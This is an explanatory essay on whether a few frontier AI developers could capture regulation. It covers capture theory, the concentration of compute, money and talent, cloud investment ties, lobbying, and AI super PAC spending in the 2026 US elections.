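# How the concentration of AI in a few companies could lead to regulatory capture and influence over governments and militaries

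## What the concern is and what counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, banks and drug makers. In the 2020s it has become a common accusation in debates about artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems and governments are still deciding how to regulate those companies.

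The systems in question are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability at the time. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. They all need large amounts of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Nvidia designs many of the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres full of them. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Big AI" for roughly this group, including both newer firms, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and older technology companies that have reorganised themselves around AI.

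A developer also decides who can use a model. It can sell access to the public, or keep the model unreleased, available only to its own staff and selected partners. It can also release open weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, so that others can run and modify the model. Open-source AI goes further by including the training code, information about the data and a licence without use restrictions. Separately, a company can do open research by publishing its methods, results and data so that outsiders can check them and build on them.

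The concern is that because so few firms can build frontier models, those firms gain money, expertise and customers who cannot easily do without them, all of which can give them influence over government. They can spend the money on lobbyists and elections, for instance through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Officials come to rely on the firms' expertise for facts about the technology, and that expertise also feeds the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates or buys from. An agency or army that has organised its work around one supplier's model may face lock-in, meaning that leaving would be too expensive, slow or risky, and its officials may then hesitate to discipline the supplier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*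 (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, but it also starts from the premise that frontier firms could hold great power over the political and regulatory system. It adds that capture need not involve corruption.

Any of these links can break. Rival companies may want opposite laws, well-funded campaigns can lose, and a government that depends on a supplier can still constrain it through courts and budgets. The chain can also lead to two different outcomes: capture, in which rules are bent to the companies' benefit, and leverage over ministries and armed forces. A company might hold such leverage without changing any rules, so claims about it need separate evidence.

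### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms buy from the state because the state has a power to coerce that they lack. Firms want the state to use that power in four ways: to give them cash subsidies, to control the entry of new rivals, to hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and to fix prices.

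Stigler thought that firms would usually prefer barriers to new competitors over cash subsidies, because newcomers would soon arrive to share a subsidy. His main example was the US quotas on imported oil. He estimated that they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the refiners just as well. But a subsidy would have attracted new refiners, while the quotas kept the gains among the existing ones. In air travel, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

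Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain why voters put up with this, according to a 2021 article in the online publication ProMarket. A refinery owner with millions at stake will pay for a lobbyist, but a motorist who loses a few dollars a year will not read the rule or organise against it.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his theory. His best statistical case concerned the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Stigler read the last of these as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, repeat the objection that states with long rail hauls may just be thinly populated,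 so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. Even in Stigler's own data, the largest firms did not get all the benefits of regulation. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

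In 1976 Sam Peltzman put Stigler's theory into mathematical form and made it less absolute. In his model, a regulator seeks the outcome that wins the most political support from all the groups involved, including consumers, and so does not give the industry everything. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays his further point that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour big firms. Large drug companies can afford to prove a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks left the market because of the costs of the 2010 US financial reforms. A barrier to entry, in AI as elsewhere, is therefore not enough to show capture, because the rule's benefits may justify it.

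Stigler described firms that acquire regulation, but many firms would rather be rid of it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, gave the name "corrosive capture" to cases in which organised firms make rules, or their enforcement, weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. They suspect it played a part in much of what alarmed people about banks and oil companies in recent decades. One of its tools is preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two US banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

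Both forms are easy to imagine for AI. A licence that only the richest developers could afford would be Stigler's kind. The corrosive kind might be an exemption, a purely voluntary code, or a higher compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply to a model). A company can also pursue some of both by asking the legislature to write its existing practices into law, which adds no new costs for the company but requires its competitors to catch up.

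Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule, or with an entirely new rule and agency. It is weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of a rule that is still worth having. They think weak capture is probably widespread, and that observers who find it conclude too often that the whole regulation should be repealed.

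### A test in two parts

The definition at the top of this section comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of US policy on general-purpose AI that adapted it from older literature. It has two conditions, and both must hold. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, whether in the content of the rules, their enforcement or the design of the institutions that make them, and that outcome must result from industry influence on policymakers. Three invented cases show how these conditions work.

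Suppose a developer lobbies for a law that requires all frontier developers to report serious accidents, and the law passes and benefits the public. The developer influenced the law and may even profit from it, since it was already filing such reports and its rivals were not. This is still not regulatory capture, because the public did not lose.

Suppose a legislature, frightened by an accident, passes an expensive licensing rule that makes nobody safer. No company asked for the rule, but the largest ones gain from it because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. This is bad policy, but it is not capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that industries can benefit from a rule through mistakes, coincidence or bureaucratic drift, so the fact that some companies gained does not by itself show capture.

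In the third case, a company lobbies against a safety rule, the legislature weakens the rule, and the public is worse off. Most real accusations look like this. The test also requires that the lobbying caused the harm, which the order of events cannot show. The legislature might have weakened the rule anyway, to save money or because voters disliked it. As Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, "Lobbying is observable; influence is not." To find influence, one has to estimate what officials would have done without the lobbying.

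Carpenter and Moss set a still higher standard. They require an explicit account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that requiring intent may make them miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the railways' new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come round to the railways' view in time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen. For an AI law, better evidence might be an early draft without a certain exemption,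 a memo in which a company requested the exemption, and officials who changed their minds after reading the memo.

Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in policymaking inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where companies know things about their systems that regulators need to learn. But companies tend to provide useful and self-serving information together. A former congressional staffer told the researchers about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. These officials had real expertise, and they mixed it with points that suited the company.

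### What experts saw in early 2024

The same study reflects how things looked at an early stage, in January and February 2024, when the researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They spoke to one serving and one former congressional staffer, five people from universities and research organisations, and ten from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these ten in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

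Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and remedies officials talk about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For instance, companies tell officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in ten, and information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, came up in nine. These counts reflect the opinions of a small, non-random sample of informed people about which channels they noticed, and don't measure how much any channel affected a law.

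The interviewees' fears were more surprising, given the theory's history. Most worried that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that the concern applied. One said that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully and so were not trying to use regulation to keep competitors out, a reason specific to the time of the interview. The other thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

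Most interviewees also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warned against declaring capture while the debates were still going on, and offered only preliminary remedies, mainly more technical expertise in government and civil society. There was little to capture at the time, because neither the United States, the United Kingdom, nor the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Later sections cover what has changed since.

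### Why the public interest is the hard part

Judging whether a policy goes against the public interest requires some idea of what that interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Some of the goals conflict, so a person who prioritizes innovation may think that weakening a bill serves the public interest, while a person who prioritizes privacy thinks the opposite.

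Coglianese observes that the political left tends to find capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, and the right in strict laws that burden small firms and newcomers. Two publications from 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues that hurried laws for new technologies entrench incumbents, that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, harm and contract. Birhane and colleagues see capture in the retreat from regulation and want governments to treat it as an emergency, a response that would itself contribute to capture if Dickinson is right.

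Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" more broadly than the two-part test allows. They listed 27 mechanisms, searched 100 news articles for them and counted 249 instances. But the list includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing laws, and a company can do either without obtaining any policy outcome. They chose the first 25 articles from a collection about regulation and capture. Two people read each article, and for 35 of the 100 they had identified no mechanism in common before they conferred. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their work is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it does not show how often the tactics succeeded or whether they harmed the public.

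An industry's success in weakening a rule does not prove regulatory capture. Coglianese imagines a regulator whose draft rule would cost an industry tens of billions of dollars, and lobbyists who get that cost reduced to a few billion. If the draft's costs were grossly out of proportion to its benefits, the lobbying may not have harmed the public.

Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging capture against the intent of the statutes a legislature has passed. By this standard, an agency is captured to the extent that an industry has pulled it away from a statute's purpose. This works tolerably well for an agency that applies an old law, but it helps much less with AI, where much of the dispute is over whether to pass a statute at all and what to put in it. Carpenter and Moss recommend a harder approach, which is to describe the public interest specifically enough that someone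 else could show the description is wrong. Anyone who calls a weakened AI bill a case of capture then has to say what the stronger bill would have done for the public, and why that would have outweighed the drawbacks.

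## Why the most capable AI is held by a few companies

Few companies build frontier AI because it takes enormous amounts of compute, money, skilled staff and data, and a company that already has plenty of one of these can get the others more easily. US law doesn't reserve frontier AI for large companies or require a licence to train a model.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with the equivalent of one million H100s could simultaneously train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In 2024, most of the computing power OpenAI used for research went into experiments rather than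 the final training of its models. A newcomer therefore has to budget for many failed attempts as well as the final training run.

Developers need money years in advance because they reserve chips and data centres long before they use them. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. Suppliers are unlikely to accept a promise on that scale from a small firm. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing. Google and Meta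 can also draw on profits from their older businesses.

Large firms can outbid small ones for researchers too. When Meta decided in 2025 to catch up in frontier AI, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Researchers need chips to test ideas at scale. Big companies have also hired the leaders of start-ups and paid to license their technology without buying the firms. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June and Google with Character.AI that August. Anthropic plans a class of employee stock that would discourage departures. The stock has limited voting rights, which holders lose if they join a competitor, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn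 chip notes* (2026).

The advantage in data is harder to quantify. Companies that run large platforms can train models on what their users post, while a start-up has no such data. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that companies can also pass training data to each other through partnerships.

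Even a well-funded newcomer must get its chips from a small group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers rent, but it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer who has written software for it cannot easily switch to another brand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design chips, but at the time of the FTC study customers could use them only by renting them through those companies' clouds. Some developers had waited months for access to AI servers. Supply tightened again in 2026, and the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent.

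Most of the chips belong to five US hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

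### Why a small rival struggles to match the price

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it afterwards or a hundred million. Serving those people costs more with each one who joins. The average cost per customer is therefore:

average cost = (fixed training cost ÷ number of customers) + running cost per customer

Suppose an established developer spends $6 billion a year on research and training and has 100 million customers, each of whom costs $60 a year to serve. Its average cost per customer is $60 for research and training plus $60 for running the model, or $120. An entrant spends the same $6 billion to develop an equally good model but has only 10 million customers. Its average cost per customer is $600 plus $60, or $660.

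If the established firm charges $130, it earns $10 on each customer. At that price, the entrant would lose $530 on each customer, or $5.3 billion a year. It would lose money even if serving customers cost nothing, because training alone costs $600 per customer. To match the established firm's cost of $120 per customer, the entrant would have to train its model for $600 million, a tenth of what the established firm spends on training.

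The numbers are invented, but the even split between training and running costs at the larger firm is realistic. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. Size helps a developer less when it spends more on serving each customer, because that cost per customer doesn't shrink as the firm grows. New models also make old ones obsolete, so the entrant has to keep paying for training while it waits for customers.

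An entrant may still get around this if investors cover its losses while it grows, if it builds a specialised product that customers will pay more for, or if it finds a much cheaper way to train its models.

### How concentrated the market is

To measure concentration, economists often start with the combined share of the largest firms. Venture capital is the money that investors put into young private companies. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion of it, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion (KPMG, 2026). Together, the three raised $172.6 billion, or about 84 percent of the money in the quarter's ten largest deals and 52 percent of all venture capital invested in the world.

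That quarter was exceptional. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) shows that venture investment in the United States fell by almost half the next quarter, to $144.9 billion, and that only two AI deals exceeded $10 billion. Venture capital figures also leave out Google and Meta, which don't need venture funding.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index distinguishes a market with one dominant firm from one with several firms of about equal size, which the combined share of the top firms does not. It squares each firm's percentage share before adding them up, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

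Applied to Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute that five frontier developers were using in December 2025, the index comes out as follows:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
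| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The top three have 74 percent. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, but the index stays between about 2,200 and 2,450 across that range.

A score of 2,219 counts as highly concentrated, but five equal firms would score 2,000, so the score is high mainly because the calculation includes only five developers. Epoch AI's reference estimate of all AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025 is 16 million units. The five developers had about 38 percent of that, and their squared shares add up to only about 325. Much of the rest probably served smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media. Whether AI looks concentrated therefore depends on whether those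 other uses count as part of the same market. The count limited to the five developers is more relevant to who can build a frontier model.

Revenue is a worse guide at present. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic reported a run rate, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, of about $81 billion. OpenAI's was about $50 billion. But the two companies count some sales made through cloud companies differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model this way, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain such sales (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Counted roughly Anthropic's way, OpenAI's figure in September was $70 billion. This change reduces Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined revenue from 62 percent to 54 percent. The index for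 the pair falls from about 5,280 to about 5,030, but these scores are of little use because any two firms score at least 5,000. A proper calculation would need the AI revenue of Google, Meta and xAI on the same basis.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could also pull further ahead of the rest. In a calculation by Epoch AI, they start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth that fast would soon require the world to build chips and data centres much faster than it does now.

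### Who invests in, lends to and supplies whom

The companies that sell computing power to AI developers also own stakes in them. The FTC ordered companies to hand over documents and studied three of these partnerships. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

Much of this money returns to the investor, because the developers had agreed to spend a large part of it on their partner's cloud services. FTC staff called this arrangement "circular spending". Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment that came with Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. The investor thus gains both a stake in the developer and a large customer. It also limits its risk because, as one cloud company noted in its internal documents, it can use the data centres itself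 or rent them to someone else if the developer fails.

Besides a financial return, the partnerships gave some cloud companies the right to advise the developer or to hear of major decisions in advance. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. The cloud companies could also learn about their partners' models, finances and customers while building competing models.

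FTC staff saw three dangers: cloud companies might deny computing to their partners' rivals, developers might find it too expensive to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might exploit what they learned from the partnerships. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, warned in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". But the staff had not studied the effects on competition or assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by a colleague, voted to publish the facts but dissented from the part about possible dangers, which he called speculation based on three partnerships and less than a year's work. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) also wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies.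 He became chair of the agency a few days later. The UK's competition authority opened and later closed inquiries into Amazon's and Google's ties with Anthropic.

Since then, the two developers have become less dependent on any single cloud company. OpenAI, which began using Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave in April 2026. It also rents a data centre complex in Memphis and part of another from its rival xAI, for up to $15 billion a year in total. So the fear of lock-in has not come true for the largest customers. Start-ups have much less bargaining power, and the same rush for chips probably raised the prices they pay.

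The financial ties have grown much larger. Broadcom rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay that rent. The interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on whether the company meets revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, Rijo reports.

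These investors influence Anthropic through the computing they supply and the conditions they attach to their money. They have little formal say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

Nvidia both supplies AI companies and invests in them. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft announced that they would invest up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion, respectively, in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also depends on its four or five largest customers, which bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Several of these customers design chips that compete with Nvidia's, so they do not depend on it entirely.

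### Reasons to doubt that the leaders are secure

A market with few firms can still be competitive, and the lead in AI revenue has already changed. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of it. By the end of July 2026, it had reached a reported $65 billion and overtaken OpenAI's (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's position could be "fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. OpenAI's revenue did not grow between September and November 2026, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

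The entrant in the example failed because it spent as much on training as the leader. If it can copy methods that others paid to discover, it may need to spend far less, which would weaken the cost argument. The best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). However, developers keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so outsiders cannot see the whole gap.

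The evidence on prices is mixed. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, and Chinese developers are finding ways to make strong models smaller and cheaper to run. If people come to run such models on their own phones and computers, demand for central data centres may fall. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) compares this possibility to the fall in demand for fibre-optic cable in the early 2000s. But so far demand has grown faster than supply, which is why the cost of renting chips rose in 2026. Cheaper computing also does more to help a firm copy last year's model than build next year's, because the leading firms spend their savings on larger training runs.

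Investors may also lose patience. Shares tied to AI fell in the autumn of 2026, and such falls can hurt companies that need outside money to pay for computing. Anthropic had more than enough cash for the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, but not for the hundreds of billions due later. But a long slump might concentrate the market further, because smaller developers could run out of money first and leave Google and Meta with a larger share.

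### Why market power and political power are different things

Companies that compete for customers can still work together in politics if they are few and share an interest. Suppose a change in the law would be worth $1 billion to an industry, and the campaign to win it would cost $100 million. In an industry of five equal firms, each would gain $200 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, each would gain only $1 million, so none would pay for it alone. Stigler used this reasoning about collective action to explain why refiners organise and motorists do not.

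AI companies may spend money opposing each other when their interests differ, for instance over a safety law whose requirements only some of them already meet. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration, but not whether firms agree. Five firms that agree, with a score of 2,000, may have more political influence than two firms that score 5,000 and lobby against each other. Investments between companies may bring their interests closer, since a cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money if a law harms that developer.

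The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think that the companies' wealth matters more than the rivalry between them. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres in 2026, and money on that scale can overcome political resistance. In Saline Township, Michigan (population 3,000), local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. But local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), though Schneier and Sanders believe it works best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead anyway.

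Schneier and Sanders also discuss what looks like the best evidence against their view. In a 2026 Democratic congressional primary in New York, political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the debate over AI safety. Schneier and Sanders reply that both companies profit when people believe their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important challenge. They see the dispute as more about marketing than principle.

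They offer no evidence about the companies' motives, and the two sides did want different laws. But their argument about the political agenda doesn't depend on motives. Two rivals can fight over safety rules and still both benefit if the campaign leaves out other proposals, such as a tax on AI computing, publicly controlled AI, or public financing of elections.

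## Lobbying, election spending and the movement of staff

AI companies' spending on opposing sides of the New York primary was their most public contest of 2026, but companies also seek influence in Washington less publicly by paying lobbyists, donating to presidential inaugurations and hiring people who have worked in government. US disclosure rules differ for each of these, so the public can see some of the spending in detail and some of it hardly at all.

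### Registered lobbying

A company may spend as much as it likes on lobbying lawmakers and officials. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people generally have to register if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. Every quarter, their employer reports roughly how much it spent, which issues and bills it lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress or agencies it contacted. It does not have to name the officials or say what it asked them for. The reports also leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and the lobbying of state legislatures.

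AI developers' spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

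The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent the most in the third quarter, $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million, according to a count by the nonprofit Issue One cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But each company reports one total for all its issues, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's or Alphabet's lobbying concerned AI.

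Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, lobbying on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Spending totals do not show whether a company lobbied for or against a measure such as a safety standard. The two-part test for capture depends on that and on whether the public lost as a result.

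### How money reaches elections and inaugurations

A company can't give its own money to a candidate for Congress. Its employees can each give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and the company can run a political action committee, funded by their voluntary contributions, that can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from these two sources.

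Super PACs have no such limits. They grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which let companies spend their own money on independent campaigning. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

A nonprofit "social welfare" group does not have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor, not the people or companies that funded the nonprofit. Campaign-finance lawyers call this dark money. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one example, in which a nonprofit called Public First Action gave $24.3 million to three super PACs, one for Democratic candidates, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic has announced donations to Public First Action, but the FEC filings do not show whose money reached the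 super PACs.

Super PAC spending can also be hard to trace. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

Inaugural committees, which pay for the festivities when a president takes office, may accept unlimited sums from companies. They have to report their donors but not how they spend the money. For Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Meta, Amazon and Google gave $1 million each, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million personally. Because these gifts come after the election, their main political use is to win goodwill. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls the fundraising an "open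 invitation for corporate bribery" and argues that the industry's money led to clear policy gains. The administration's AI policy suited much of the industry, but Trump already favoured light regulation and might have adopted the policy without the gifts.

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, also found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to AI-linked super PACs and dark money groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, put AI super PACs' spending on candidates at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The rest of the $180 million includes money the groups had not spent or had used for other purposes.

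White, an independent researcher, also tracks cryptocurrency industry spending, which headlines often combine with AI spending for a total of $250 million. Crypto super PACs accounted for $170.5 million of that across 100 seats, mostly helping Republicans. Of the AI money, about $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

### Leading the Future against Public First

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Koltai reports that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. The network wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It runs one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

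Public First formed months later to oppose it. Public First supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without an adequate federal replacement. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. This condition has limited effect because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

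Both networks tell voters little about AI. Leading the Future's money paid for an online advertisement in Utah that praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran pro-Trump or anti-Trump advertisements, depending on the audience. Voters who chose these candidates were therefore not endorsing either network's view of AI regulation, though the candidates could easily find out who had paid for the advertisements.

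The largest clash came in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other counts of the total range from Sledge's $21.3 million for the two networks to the $27 million reported by Fortune (2026), which includes other groups that supported Bores. By Sledge's figures, this race accounted for 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending.

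Bores, Leading the Future's target, finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores lost even though his supporters had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. NPR's reporters thought the heavy advertising had mostly raised his profile in a crowded field, and Bores said it had drawn attention to AI as an issue. It is impossible to say which side's spending worked without knowing how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

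After the primaries, Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

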